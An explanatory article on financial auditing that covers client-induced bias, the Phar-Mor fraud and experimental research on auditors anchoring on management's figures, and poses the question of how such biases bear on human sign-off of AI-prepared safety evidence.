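# Auditor judgment, anchoring and client-induced bias, and what they imply for human approval of AI systems

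## What does an auditor decide, and who prepares the figures?

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and signs an opinion on whether readers can rely on them. Shareholders, lenders, suppliers and regulators use the opinion because they cannot go through the company's books themselves. The company's management prepares the statements, and managers often gain from making the company look good. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, pointed out that many pay plans depend on reported results. Auditors therefore spend much of their time judging figures that someone else has produced. Researchers study how much those figures, and the people who prepared them, influence the auditor's conclusions.

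Accountants call the company being audited the client, which in practice means its management. The word is slightly misleading, because the audit is meant for outsiders. US Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in a 1984 opinion that the auditor acts as a "public watchdog" and owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, stockholders and the investing public.

### From the client's draft to the signed opinion

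The rules below come from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards and inspects audit firms. Most of the examples use an invented retailer with a yearly profit of $10 million.

The client first closes its books and drafts the financial statements. Every figure in that draft is an unaudited balance until the auditor has tested it.

To plan the tests, the auditor then sets materiality, the size at which a misstatement could change the decisions of people who rely on the statements. For the retailer, this might be $500,000. PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires the auditor to express materiality as a specified amount, because that amount determines which tests to run and how far to take them. The auditor also sets a lower limit for single accounts, say $400,000, since several smaller errors can add up to a material one. Some smaller misstatements can matter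 on their own, for instance where a deal with a related party involves a conflict of interest. The auditor already uses the client's figures at this stage, taking the company's earnings into account, and may work from preliminary statements if the final ones do not exist yet.

The auditor also forms expectations, which are estimates of what the figures should be. In an analytical procedure, the auditor compares the client's figure with an expectation and investigates any large difference. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures* gives the example of interest expense, which an auditor can predict from a company's debt and the interest rates on it. If the retailer owed $20 million at 6 percent, the auditor would expect $1.2 million of interest. If the books show $600,000, the gap exceeds the limit and somebody has to explain it. Management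 may answer that it repaid half the loan in January. Under PCAOB's *AS 2305*, the auditor should ordinarily corroborate that answer with other evidence, which here could be a statement from the bank. *AS 2305* also warns that these procedures alone are poorly suited to finding fraud, because managers who override the company's controls can alter the relationships the auditor is checking.

Interest is an easy case because a bank can confirm it. But much of a modern balance sheet consists of accounting estimates, which rest on assumptions and forecasts because nobody can observe the figures directly. If customers owe the retailer $30 million and management expects 2 percent of it never to arrive, the resulting $600,000 allowance is an accounting estimate. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the auditor can test the estimate by examining the method, data and assumptions the company used, developing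 an independent expectation, or looking at what happened after the year ended, such as which customers paid. The auditor can also combine these approaches.

An auditor who builds an independent expectation may still use the company's data, assumptions or methods after testing them, and is supposed to consider the company's process and significant assumptions in any case. So the auditor will normally have studied the client's reasoning before producing their own figure. In the extreme case, the auditor derives the expectation from the number being tested. According to PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, the board proposed in June 2024 to forbid this "circular auditing" in analytical procedures. It was still a proposal in December 2025.

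The auditor records tests, evidence and conclusions in workpapers, which a more senior auditor reviews. An audit manager might send back the file on the retailer's interest because it contains management's explanation but nothing from the bank. When an analytical procedure is the main test of an important figure, the auditor must record the expectation, the result of the comparison and any further work on large differences. The reviewer mostly sees what the junior auditor chose to look for and write down.

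Suppose past defaults persuade the auditor that 5 percent of the retailer's $30 million is lost, so the allowance should be $1.5 million and the client's figure overstates profit by $900,000. The auditor then negotiates with management, starting with a proposed adjustment, which is a correction that the client is asked to make. Management might agree to correct $600,000. The remaining $300,000 is below materiality, so the auditor may waive it, meaning leave it uncorrected. Many such disputes concern aggressive accounting, which favours the client and is at or beyond the limit of what the standards permit. An example could be recording a sale in December when the customer may still return the goods in January. Where the standards leave room for judgment, the client can usually offer some argument for its treatment.

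PCAOB's *AS 2810* requires the auditor, before signing, to weigh all the relevant evidence, including any that contradicts the client's claims, and any misstatements the client has left uncorrected. The auditor usually issues an unqualified or "clean" opinion, which means that the statements fairly present the company's position under the accounting rules. The opinion provides reasonable assurance but not a guarantee.

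The auditor also considers whether the company can stay in business. A going-concern opinion is an audit report stating substantial doubt that it can; the retailer might receive one if a large loan fell due in June and no bank would renew it. Under PCAOB's *AS 2415*, financial reporting assumes the company will survive unless significant information suggests otherwise, ordinarily information about its inability to pay its debts as they come due. Center for Audit Quality's *Going Concern Management and Auditor Responsibilities* quotes the standard's statement that auditors do not have to predict the future. If a company fails within a year of a report that raised no doubt, that does not in itself indicate a bad audit, so researchers cannot simply count such bankruptcies as errors.

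### Who hires the auditor, and who pushes back

MIT Sloan Management Review reported in 1997 that management hired and paid the auditor and could dismiss it at will. Competition had made the problem worse by leading firms to bid below cost for the first year or two to win a client, which gave them a strong reason to keep it afterwards. Many firms also earned more from consulting for a client than from auditing it. Payments for such other services are called non-audit fees. An unfavourable opinion could put both the audit and non-audit fees at risk.

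In 2002, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the audit committee, a group of directors from outside management, responsible for appointing and paying a listed company's auditor, though the money still comes from the company.

The auditor can also raise matters with the committee without going through management. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 16* (since renumbered), the auditor must tell the committee about the audit strategy, including how far the audit will rely on the company's own internal auditors. Regulators provide a second check. The PCAOB inspects audit firms' work, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, can bring cases. In a public statement, *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, an SEC official warned of a bias among auditors, who may concentrate on the risk of honest error and overlook signs of fraud.

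Investors can also sue auditors. One jury held the auditors of Miniscribe, a company that had falsified its statements, liable for $200 million, and audit firms paid hundreds of millions more over failed savings and loan associations. Audit firms also risk their reputation, which is most of what they have to sell, since a signature that lenders distrust is of little use to a client. It is less clear how strongly these threats influence an auditor at the moment of decision, because a displeased client can leave within the year, while a lawsuit would come later, if at all.

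### Phar-Mor

Phar-Mor was a discount drugstore chain from Youngstown, Ohio. Its president, Michael Monus, set prices so low that the company lost money while it grew to 300 stores. *How to Steal $500 Million* (Gilmore, Judge and Solman, 1994), a television documentary, reconstructed the cover-up with help from the finance staff who had carried it out. To hide one loss of $12 million, the staff divided it among 129 stores, about $93,000 each, and raised the recorded value of each store's inventory to match. A six-pack of Coke that sold for $1.98 might be recorded at $2.30. The accountants tracked the true figures in a separate "subledger".

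An auditor can catch this by watching staff count the stock. Phar-Mor's auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had won the work with a very low bid and wanted to limit its cost, according to the documentary. They checked four of the 129 stores, and Phar-Mor learned months ahead which four. They also accepted inventory figures that the chief financial officer, Patrick Finn, could not support with documents, and they signed a clean opinion year after year.

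The fraud came to light through a cheque rather than an audit test. In 1992 a shareholder, Edward J. DeBartolo Sr., alerted the company to an $80,000 payment to a travel agency on behalf of a basketball league that Monus had founded, according to The Business Journal's *How Phar-Mor Came Tumbling Down*, which draws on the bankruptcy examiner's report. Phar-Mor filed for bankruptcy that August.

Sources disagree on the size of the fraud. MIT Sloan Management Review put the overstatement of earnings at $985 million over three years. The SEC's complaint, as summarised in its *Litigation Release No. 14716* (1995), gave $290 million for the fiscal years 1987 to 1991 and about $238 million for 1992, or about $528 million over six years. The Business Journal lists other totals, from a first estimate of $350 million to the prosecutors' $1.1 billion, which included loans and share purchases that people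 had made in reliance on the false statements. In the MIT Sloan article's account, the $985 million is the figure most relevant to reported earnings, but it does not match the SEC's numbers, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact amount.

In February 1996 a federal jury found Coopers liable to a group of investors. In Roanoke Times' *Jury Rules Against Phar-Mor Accountants* (1996), the firm's chairman, Nicholas Moore, called Phar-Mor's former senior management "the real villains". The firm's lawyer had already told the documentary makers that an accountant is a watchdog and not a bloodhound, and that managers who set out to fool an auditor are very hard to catch. The trial judge, Ziegler (1996), in *Edward J. DeBartolo Corp. v. Coopers & Lybrand*, threw out the claims based on the statements for 1984 to 1986 because the investors had not shown that those statements were materially wrong.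 He let the verdict stand for 1987 onwards, though he thought the state-law fraud claims "exceedingly close". He held that the jury had enough evidence to find that Coopers was reckless in claiming to have followed auditing standards, and that an audit which did follow them would have uncovered the fraud.

Legal recklessness is weak evidence of what an auditor believed about the inventory, or why. The investors suing the firm contended that the partner in charge, Gregory Finerty, was eager for business after the firm had passed him over for extra profit-sharing, and he did go on to sell services to relatives and associates of Monus. But an auditor with no wish to please anybody could have signed the same opinions if he had planned a test that took little work and met determined liars.

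### Three routes to a wrong approval

In the earlier example of the retailer's unpaid bills, management expects to lose 2 percent, but the evidence supports 5 percent. A competent auditor could come to approve the 2 percent estimate in at least three ways.

One is anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen pulls their later estimate toward it. The auditor reads "2 percent" in the client's file, then works out her own figure and arrives at 3 percent. That puts the allowance at $900,000, only $300,000 above the client's, so she accepts the client's figure. This can happen even if she wants nothing from the client. According to an SEC release on the auditing of estimates, cognitive bias could lead auditors to anchor on management's figures.

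Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so that it supports a conclusion one wants, within the limits of what can be justified. Here the auditor would like the client to be right, so she begins to see the worst year of defaults as exceptional and reads a hopeful forecast less critically than she would have read a gloomy one. She too reaches 3 percent and believes the figure is right.

An auditor can also get the answer right and then soften it. Suppose she calculates 5 percent and is sure of it. After an unpleasant meeting with the finance director, she waives the adjustment or describes it more mildly in the file.

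The published accounts, and quite possibly the workpapers, look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review observed that the profession's calls for independence assume the softening story, in which auditors judge correctly and go wrong only when they report. If that is what happens, moral appeals and penalties can help. They can help much less if the error enters while the auditor is still forming the judgment. The article makes the much stronger claim that the error usually does enter then, and that independence was therefore psychologically impossible under the arrangements of the time.

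Experiments are the best way to tell the routes apart, because the researcher can give every participant the same case file and vary one thing at random. To detect anchoring, the researcher shows the client's figure to some auditors but not others before they make their estimates. To detect motivated reasoning, the researcher keeps the evidence fixed, changes whom the auditor works for or which answer the client prefers, and asks for a private judgment that the client will never see. Softening should appear as a gap between that judgment and the one the auditor is willing to report. Experiments are less realistic than actual audits, though, because an hour-long case has no partner reviewing the file and no client whom the auditor has known for years.

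In surveys, practising auditors report what they have done or seen. Surveys are best suited to studying softening, because an auditor who has backed down generally knows it, although she may not want to admit it. They are nearly useless for studying anchoring, because the affected auditor may not have noticed it.

Archival studies use the records of real audits. A researcher might compare companies in similar financial trouble to see whether those that pay high non-audit fees receive fewer going-concern opinions. The stakes are real and the samples can be large, but public records mostly show the result that the auditor and the client reached. For example, most researchers had inferred auditors' materiality levels from companies' disclosures about corrected errors, which reflect decisions by auditor and management together. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* instead used the actual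 amounts, from inspection documents that the eight largest accounting firms had submitted to the PCAOB. Such data show what auditors decided, but researchers usually still have to infer why, since clients that pay more also tend to differ in other ways.

All of this bears on a second question, about how people judge AI-prepared evidence when they must approve or refuse the training or deployment of an AI system. This evidence consists of test results, analyses or safety arguments produced largely by AI systems. Approval, or sign-off, by a person or committee resembles an auditor's in one respect, because the reviewers see a finished answer before they have formed a view. It may differ in others. An AI system does not pay its reviewer and cannot take its business to a rival firm, though the company that employs the reviewer may badly want a yes. How does this position affect human judgment,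 and how much of the research on auditors still applies?

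## Do auditors anchor on the client's figures?

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked for an exact estimate. According to Plous's *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the median estimate was 45 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 65 and 25 percent among those who saw it stop at 10, even though the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations.

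An auditor is more like an estate agent looking at an asking price. Plous also describes an experiment by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987), who let estate agents spend twenty minutes in a house in Tucson with an official appraisal of $135,000. The agents all got the same ten-page packet about the house and its neighbourhood, except that the listing price varied from $119,900 to $149,900. Agents who saw the lowest price thought the house would appraise at $114,204 on average, and agents who saw the highest price thought $128,754. A $30,000 difference in the listing price therefore moved their estimates by about $14,500. When asked for their three main considerations, only one agent in ten mentioned the listing price. Some may not have wanted to admit using it, but many probably hadn't noticed its influence.

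Tversky and Kahneman explained the effect as insufficient adjustment. People start from the number in front of them, move in the direction they think is right, and stop too soon. With the retailer's unpaid bills, the auditor would start from management's 2 percent and stop at 3, short of the 5 that the evidence supports.

The other main account, selective accessibility, comes from the psychologists Mussweiler and Strack, who argue that people who see a number recall knowledge that fits it. The auditor who reads "2 percent" thinks of the customers who always pay and the years with few defaults, and these are still the easiest to remember when she makes her own estimate. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, describe selective accessibility as the most widely accepted explanation of anchoring, but add that psychologists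 still argue about the mechanism.

Neither account fits all the evidence comfortably. Paying people for accurate answers does not eliminate anchoring, which is awkward for insufficient adjustment if people stop early merely to save effort. Absurd anchors also work, which is awkward for the other account. George Quattrone and colleagues (1984) shifted people's estimates by asking whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and it is hard to think of anything people know that would fit that number.

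The two accounts differ in how much of an audit anchoring would affect. If the auditor has only adjusted too little from the client's figure, her estimate is off, but she could still investigate with an open mind. If the figure has also changed which facts come to mind, her investigation is likely to favor the client too.

### Early experiments with auditors

Auditors can anchor on a number they are given, even though they are trained to question numbers. Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, tested whether auditors' judgments follow the formal rules for reasoning under uncertainty or start from an anchor. They asked some auditors whether significant fraud by executives occurred in more or fewer than 10 of every 1,000 companies audited by the largest accounting firms, and asked others the same question with 200 in place of 10. All the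 auditors then gave their own estimates. According to *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, those who had first considered 10 gave estimates around a third as high as those who had considered 200.

Bazerman, in *Judgment and Decision Making*, reports a similar result from using an adapted version of the question in class. The low-threshold group's estimates are about half as high as the high-threshold group's, and most people in his classes say the threshold did not affect them.

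The fraud question shows that auditors can anchor, but it is weak evidence that they anchor on clients' figures. The number came from a researcher and concerned a frequency that no auditor could look up. An arbitrary number would probably have the most influence in such a case. The question was also only one of several experiments in the paper, so it cannot establish how auditors reason in general.

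In 1982, Kinney and Uecker tested for anchoring in tasks closer to ordinary audit work. Their participants were audit seniors, who have a few years' experience and run much of the work on site. One task was analytical review, an older name for analytical procedures. The other was compliance testing, in which the auditor checks a sample of transactions to see whether the company's staff followed its controls. The seniors' judgments were consistent with anchoring in both tasks. Kinney and Uecker noted that it may be important for auditors to form expectations without considering the client's recorded values. A task force of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants used the compliance-testing results in developing an auditing standard on sampling.

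Butler ran two experiments with experienced auditors to find out what they anchored on in the compliance test. In such a test, an auditor might find that 3 of 100 sampled invoices lack a manager's approval, and then have to judge the risk that the rate among all invoices is unacceptably high. Kinney and Uecker had suggested that auditors start from even odds, or 50 percent, and adjust from there. Butler pointed out that they could instead start from the highest error rate the audit can tolerate, or from the rate they expected to find. The auditors did anchor, apparently on an "internal anchor" of 5 to 10 percent that they had brought with them, and not on even odds or any value stated in the problem.

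Other researchers have also found auditors using starting points that the client did not supply. *Analysis of Auditors’ Perceptions and Over‐reliance on Negative Information* (Morris, 1993) found that auditors had a negative internal anchor, whereas students had no internal anchor. In *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement* (Presutti, 1995), auditors estimated an error rate from the current year's sample. The previous year's results appeared to weaken anchoring by making them less confident that the sample rate was acceptable for the whole population. Auditors who start from their own suspicions or last year's tests may be mistaken, but the client has not set their starting point, so only some of the research on anchoring in audits concerns the client's influence.

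Experiments on analytical procedures have tested whether auditors anchor on the client's figures. In *An Investigation of Auditor Judgment in Analytical Review*, Biggs and Wild (1985) asked practising auditors for an expected value and a "noninvestigation interval", the range within which they would accept the client's figure without looking further. They varied how much audited information the auditors had. According to Pike and colleagues, the auditors' estimates moved toward the client's current figure however much prior-year information they received.

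Heintz and White (1989) gave some practising auditors only audited figures from earlier years, and others the current year's unaudited figures as well. The unaudited figures again influenced the auditors' estimates, and the influence was stronger when those figures showed a decrease or reversed the earlier trend. This is a little worrying, because a break in the trend is one of the things an analytical procedure should reveal.

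However, Heintz and White found only a limited effect on whether the auditors would have investigated, because the range of figures they would accept without investigating seemed to shift and partly offset the bias. For example, suppose an auditor who has not seen the client's $11.5 million expects $10 million and would accept anything up to $11 million. An auditor who has seen it might expect $11 million but accept nothing above $11.3 million. Both would investigate. Pike and colleagues point out that anchored auditors in these early experiments also asked for more information about as often as the others. Anchoring would do little harm if auditors then judged that information fairly, but the researchers had never given it to them, so nobody knew how an anchored auditor would interpret it.

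### What anchored auditors do next

Pike and colleagues ran that missing part of the experiment. They recruited 61 seniors at a national training session held by one of the four largest accounting firms, and analysed results from the 59 who completed the task. These seniors averaged about four years' experience and had used analytical procedures extensively.

The case came from a real audit. A manufacturer reported gross profit (sales minus the cost of the goods sold) of $20.026 million, 15 percent higher than the year before. The correct figure was $19.026 million. Manufacturers often record goods at a standard cost, set in advance, and later correct it to what they actually spent. Management had failed to make this correction properly, so costs were too low and profit too high.

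All the seniors received background on the company and three years of audited statements. The researchers randomly chose 31 of them to also receive the current year's unaudited statements, including the $20.026 million figure, while the other 28 did not. Each senior then estimated what gross profit should be. Projecting past sales growth and profit margins would have given $18 million to $18.8 million.

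After that, everyone saw the client's figures and learned that the audit manager wanted the increase in gross profit investigated. The researchers supplied five possible explanations. Two were innocent (cheaper raw materials and a shift toward more profitable products), and three were accounting errors, one of which was the true cause. The seniors rated how likely each explanation was, then read the results of five audit procedures, one for each explanation. None of the results was conclusive. Finally, the seniors picked the most likely cause and rated how reasonable the client's figure was.

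| Result in Pike and colleagues | Client's figure in view | Client's figure withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Mean expectation | $19.736 million | $18.091 million |
| Average distance from the client's figure | $0.780 million | $1.935 million |
| Reasonableness of the figure before investigating (1–10) | 6.52 | 4.29 |
| Likelihood of the innocent explanations (1–10) | 6.58 | 5.81 |
| Likelihood of the error explanations (1–10) | 4.73 | 5.17 |
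| Ranked the procedure that tested the true cause as most relevant | 6 of 31 | 16 of 28 |
| Chose the true cause | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| Reasonableness of the figure after investigating (1–10) | 6.16 | 5.14 |

Only 4 of the 31 seniors who saw the figure early found the true cause, compared with 15 of the 28 who saw it later. About 65 percent of the seniors who saw it early chose an innocent explanation, compared with about 15 percent of the others. By the end, both groups had the same information and differed only in the order they had received it. The researchers had given neither group a reason to favour the client, so the difference is hard to explain by what the seniors wanted to be true.

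The anchored seniors were less likely to choose the true cause even when they recognised the right evidence. Six of them ranked the procedure that tested the true cause as the most relevant, but only two of those six chose that cause, compared with 14 of 16 in the other group. Pike and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are small.

The two groups' ratings were 2.23 points apart before the investigation and 1.02 points apart after it, so the investigation removed about half of the difference. The evidence for the remaining difference is statistically borderline. Pike and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05, but the same comparison has a p-value of 0.09 in their path analysis, a method for tracing how one variable affects another. The result for the true cause is much stronger and more useful, because an auditor who wants a correction has to tell the client what is wrong.

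Pike and colleagues take their results as support for selective accessibility. In the path analysis, seeing the client's figure early affected the final rating through the seniors' assessment of the true cause and the evidence for it. There was no significant direct effect after accounting for that assessment.

This fits selective accessibility but does not quite establish it, because the researchers did not record what came to the seniors' minds. A senior who has just estimated $19.7 million has less reason to suspect an error in $20.026 million than a colleague who estimated $18.1 million. She could prefer an innocent explanation because it follows from her own estimate, without any selective memory. The outcome is equally bad for the audit either way, because the bias in her estimate has carried over into the investigation.

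The effect may differ in a real audit, because the seniors had no time limit and nobody reviewed their work. A reviewer might catch the error, and a tight deadline might lead auditors who have not seen the client's figure to take the same shortcuts as those who have. The seniors may also have relied on the client's figure more than usual, because the client was new to all of them and only about half had ever audited a manufacturer.

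Other features of the design probably made the seniors do better. Auditors usually have to think of possible explanations themselves, and Pike and colleagues suspect that anchored auditors would mostly think of innocent ones. The researchers gave everyone a list that included the right answer. They also told everyone to investigate, which an auditor whose expectation nearly matched the client's figure might not otherwise have done.

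### Nearer the truth, and less use as a test

The anchoring index puts a number on the pull of the client's figure. It is the share of the gap between an uninformed expectation and the client's figure that closes when auditors see that figure first. The means from Pike and colleagues give, in millions of dollars:

anchoring index = (19.736 − 18.091) / (20.026 − 18.091) = 1.645 / 1.935 ≈ 0.85

An index of 0 means the client's figure had no effect, and an index of 1 means the auditors' average expectation moved all the way to it. Here, it moved 85 percent of the way. For the estate agents, the nearest equivalent is the change in their estimates divided by the change in the listing price, which is about 0.49. The comparison is rough because Northcraft and Neale showed every agent a listing price, so they had no uninformed group.

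On average, the anchored seniors made slightly better estimates than the other group. Their mean was $710,000 above the correct $19.026 million, while the other group's mean was $935,000 below it. The company's history pointed to a lower profit than it had really earned, and the client's inflated figure happened to pull the anchored seniors above the correct amount by less than the other group fell below it. With a larger overstatement, the anchored group would have been further off.

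But auditors form an expectation to judge whether the client's figure needs investigating, which depends on the gap between the two. Seniors who had not seen the client's figure gave a mean expectation $1.935 million below it. The mean for the anchored seniors was only $290,000 below, even though the client had overstated profit by $1 million. Individual anchored seniors were $780,000 away on average, which is more than $290,000 because some estimated above the client's figure and some below. The distances varied widely, with a standard deviation of $1.183 million, so a few seniors were probably far from the client's figure and many quite close to it.

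A little algebra shows what this does to the test. If the anchoring index is *k*, then:

remaining gap = (1 − *k*) × gap without anchoring

With *k* at 0.85, only 15 percent of the gap is left. Suppose an auditor investigates any client figure more than $500,000 from her expectation. If she is anchored, the figure would have to be more than $3.3 million from what she would have expected without seeing it. She might offset this by narrowing the range she accepts, as the auditors in Heintz and White's experiment seem to have done, but she would have to narrow it a great deal.

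So anchoring can make an estimate more accurate while making the test much weaker.

### The client's figure is evidence too

An obvious objection is that a sensible auditor should take the client's figures into account, so doing so isn't a bias. The client knows its own business, has every invoice, and usually reports figures that are roughly right. Its reported profit is therefore evidence of its actual profit, whereas a number from a wheel of fortune is not evidence of anything about the United Nations.

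If the only aim is the best possible estimate, she shouldn't. The standard way to combine two estimates is a precision-weighted average, in which the more reliable estimate counts for more. Let *a* be the typical size of the error in the auditor's own estimate, and *c* the typical size of the error in the client's figure (in both cases the standard deviation). Precision is one divided by the square of that size. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the best combination is:

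combined estimate = (1 − *w*) × auditor's estimate + *w* × client's figure, where *w* = *a*² / (*a*² + *c*²)

Suppose the auditor's estimates are typically off by $1.2 million and the client's figures by $500,000. Then *w* = 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.25), or about 0.85, the same as the anchoring index in the experiment. An auditor who moved 85 percent of the way to the client's figure could therefore be reasoning well if the client's errors are less than half the size of her own. That seems plausible for an honest company with good records and an auditor working from three years of past statements. The index alone cannot show that the seniors were irrational.

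The formula assumes that the client's figure is right on average, which is doubtful when managers gain from a higher profit. A more basic difficulty is that the auditor has to know *c*, how wrong the client's figures tend to be, before she can choose the weight, and she is doing the test partly to find that out. If she assumes that the client is reliable and moves her expectation most of the way to the client's figure, she can't then treat the close match as evidence of reliability, because her assumption produced it.

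Such a match is weak evidence that the client's figure is correct. Suppose the manufacturer had reported $22 million, an overstatement of almost $3 million. With the same index of 0.85, the anchored expectation would rise to about $21.4 million, leaving a gap of less than $600,000. The expectation rises with the client's figure, however false that figure is. The PCAOB proposed to forbid this kind of circular auditing in 2024, though here the auditor does it unintentionally. Pike and colleagues also call such reasoning circular.

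To avoid anchoring on the client's figure, an auditor can first form an expectation without it, then compare the two and investigate any large gap. In her final estimate of the company's profit, she can give the client's figure as much weight as the evidence supports. She may end up very close to it if the records support it, or subtract the error if she finds that management left costs uncorrected. In the experiment, a senior who began at $18.1 million and found the missing cost adjustment could have arrived at the correct $19.026 million, which is more accurate than either group's average expectation. An article in the Journal of Accountancy likewise advises auditors to develop expectations independently, from reliable data, though Pike and colleagues think it impractical to require auditors to do so before they see any current-year figures.

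An expectation formed without the client's current figure is still not fully independent of the client, because the client also supplied the figures for earlier years. Phar-Mor's accounts were false for several consecutive years, so an auditor who projected one year's inventory from the previous year's would have started with a false number. Withholding the current figure helps most when the error is new, as it was in the manufacturer's case.

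### Does it help to know about anchoring?

Misunderstanding the analytical procedure does not explain why the seniors failed. Pike and colleagues asked them three questions about how to carry it out, and 76 percent answered all three correctly while the rest got two right. Instructions may not help much. Pike and colleagues cite an experiment by McDaniel and Kinney (1995) on guidance for forming expectations in reviews of companies' interim accounts, which cover part of a year. Auditors who knew the unaudited figures again produced biased expectations, and instructions alone did not remove the bias.

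Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021), in *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, also found anchoring in a Swiss experiment with 85 auditors. The strength of the effect was related to firm size, experience, and knowledge of anchoring and behavioural research. More encouragingly, they conclude that auditors who are aware of such biases are less prone to them.

This need not contradict McDaniel and Kinney, since an auditor who has studied anchoring may know more than someone who has just read an instruction. But auditors who know about anchoring may also be more careful in general or work for firms with better procedures, in which case teaching other auditors about it might achieve little. Henrizi and colleagues also caution that their tasks were much simpler than a real analytical review, and that with so few participants the results may not be representative.

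## Does a prepared answer change what gets checked?

An auditor can estimate a company's gross profit from earlier accounts before she looks at the client's figure. With a complex accounting estimate, she usually has to read the client's spreadsheet model, including its answer, before she can test it. Pike and colleagues chose the evidence for the audit seniors in their study, but in a real audit the auditor also decides which evidence to collect, and a finished model gives her a list of things to check.

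### Testing the model or building another

For a long-lived asset, events soon after the year end may give little evidence about its value, so the auditor mainly has to choose between testing management's model step by step and building her own estimate. Most auditors test the model, according to Maksymov, Nelson and Kinney (2012) in *Effects of Procedure Frame, Procedure Verifiability, and Audit Efficiency Pressure on Planning*. The paper divides this testing into auditing the implementation, which means tracing inputs to documents and redoing the arithmetic, and auditing the assumptions, which means deciding whether the model's forecasts and rates make sense.

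In *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors to find out why problems with these audits persist, and also read PCAOB inspection reports from 2008 and 2009. According to Maksymov and colleagues' summary of the findings, auditors put too much effort into verifying parts of management's model and too little into evaluating whether the estimate is reasonable. Verifying means checking that each input has a document behind it, while evaluating means asking whether the answer is plausible and what could make it wrong.

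The interviews and inspection reports are more useful for explaining the habit than for establishing how common it is, because only 24 people were interviewed and inspection reports concentrate on audits that went badly. Griffith and colleagues attribute the habit to institutional pressures. The auditing standards of the time probably contributed. Under them, management chose its assumptions first, and the auditor then considered whether she needed to look at others. The standards stated explicitly that she was not substituting her judgment for management's. Recalculation is also easier to document than careful thought about a growth rate, because it leaves a record that a reviewer can follow line by line. Auditors may also find it hard to think of alternatives. Maksymov and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which auditors who had seen the client's assumptions struggled to come up with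 others.

For example, suppose the retailer from earlier owns a chain of garden centres, which its books value at $12 million. Management expects them to bring in $1.2 million in cash next year and 3 percent more each year after that. It uses a discount rate of 13 percent, which is the yearly return an investor would want for taking the risk. A higher discount rate makes future cash worth less today. For cash that grows steadily and indefinitely, the standard formula is:

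value = next year's cash / (discount rate − growth rate) = 1.2 / (0.13 − 0.03) = $12 million

The auditor traces the $1.2 million to signed contracts and recent sales. She finds that a 13 percent discount rate is normal for similar businesses, and that 3 percent growth matches both the board-approved budget and the past five years. The spreadsheet calculates correctly. She also obtains a report from an outside appraiser, who chose his own discount rate of 12.8 percent and arrived at $12.2 million.

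Every step checks out, but a much larger competitor is about to open beside the busiest garden centres, and 1 percent growth is now realistic. At that rate, the chain is worth $10 million. The client has overstated its value by $2 million, four times the $500,000 that counts as material. The appraiser missed this because he took his growth forecast from management. If both valuations had used 1 percent, his would have been about $10.2 million and the two would have agreed just as well. Their agreement was therefore a check on the discount rate but not on the growth forecast.

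The auditor could not find the problem by recalculating the model. Making her own estimate would reveal it only if she chose the growth rate herself instead of reusing the client's 3 percent. She would do better to ask someone other than management what that rate depends on.

Still, auditors have good reasons to test the client's model. Testing can reveal a wrong formula or an invented contract, and an independent estimate may be too imprecise to justify a correction. If the auditor valued the garden centres at between $9 million and $13 million, she could hardly insist on a correction to $10 million. She needs to do some of both, and how she divides her time between them matters a great deal.

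### The wording of the task

Maksymov and colleagues tested what influences that division. They asked 49 managers from two of the four largest accounting firms, who averaged almost eleven years of experience, to plan the audit of a rental property that the client valued at $10.6 million. The property had no market price, so the client had valued it with a model of future cash flows. The managers assigned hours to fifteen audit procedures.

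Half of the managers read procedures with positive wording, such as assessing whether management's forecasts "have been accurate historically". The other half read the same procedures with "not" added. The two versions are logically equivalent, so a competent auditor should need the same time for either. The managers budgeted an average of 2.03 hours per procedure for the positive version and 2.50 for the negative one.

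The managers also rated how easily a reviewer could tell afterwards whether someone had done each procedure properly. The negative wording added about 15 minutes where this was fairly easy to tell and 45 minutes where it was difficult. The procedures that are difficult to review typically deal with assumptions, so the wording mattered most for the work that auditors tend to neglect. Auditing standards mostly use the positive wording, under which auditors assess whether an estimate is reasonable.

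The managers did not seem to notice the effect. Twenty-seven of the 49 said that the wording would make no difference to their plans, but their budgets showed the same pattern. Of the 22 who thought it would matter, 11 expected the positive wording to require more work, five expected the negative wording to require more, and the rest gave no direction.

Pressure to save time also reduced the budgets, from 2.55 hours per procedure to 2.00. This is unsurprising, because the researchers showed the managers their own first budget and told them that the partner wanted it lower. Maksymov and colleagues predicted that managers would make deeper cuts where nobody could check the quality of the work, but found no significant evidence of this. The result counts somewhat against the view that auditors save their shortcuts for work that no one can check.

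Hours are a rough measure of scrutiny, and nobody knows the right number for this property. An auditor could spend the extra three quarters of an hour collecting more documents that support management's assumptions. The experiment is a good reason to try different wording, which takes almost no effort, but it does not show that auditors who read the negative version would catch more errors.

### A weak test that agrees

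Auditors can also rely too much on a weak test. In 2000 a panel of the Public Oversight Board, which monitored American auditors before the PCAOB existed, examined actual audit files. Where auditors had used an analytical procedure as their main test, the panel found it too weak for the purpose about 20 percent of the time.

Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, suspected that auditors overlook a test's weaknesses when it gives a welcome result. They had 67 audit seniors test the interest income of an invented bank, where an error of $525,000 would be material. The seniors first used a crude method, multiplying the average of the bank's loan balances at the start and end of the year by a single average interest rate. This ignores changes during the year, so if the bank lent heavily in spring and was repaid by December, the method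 would miss much of the interest.

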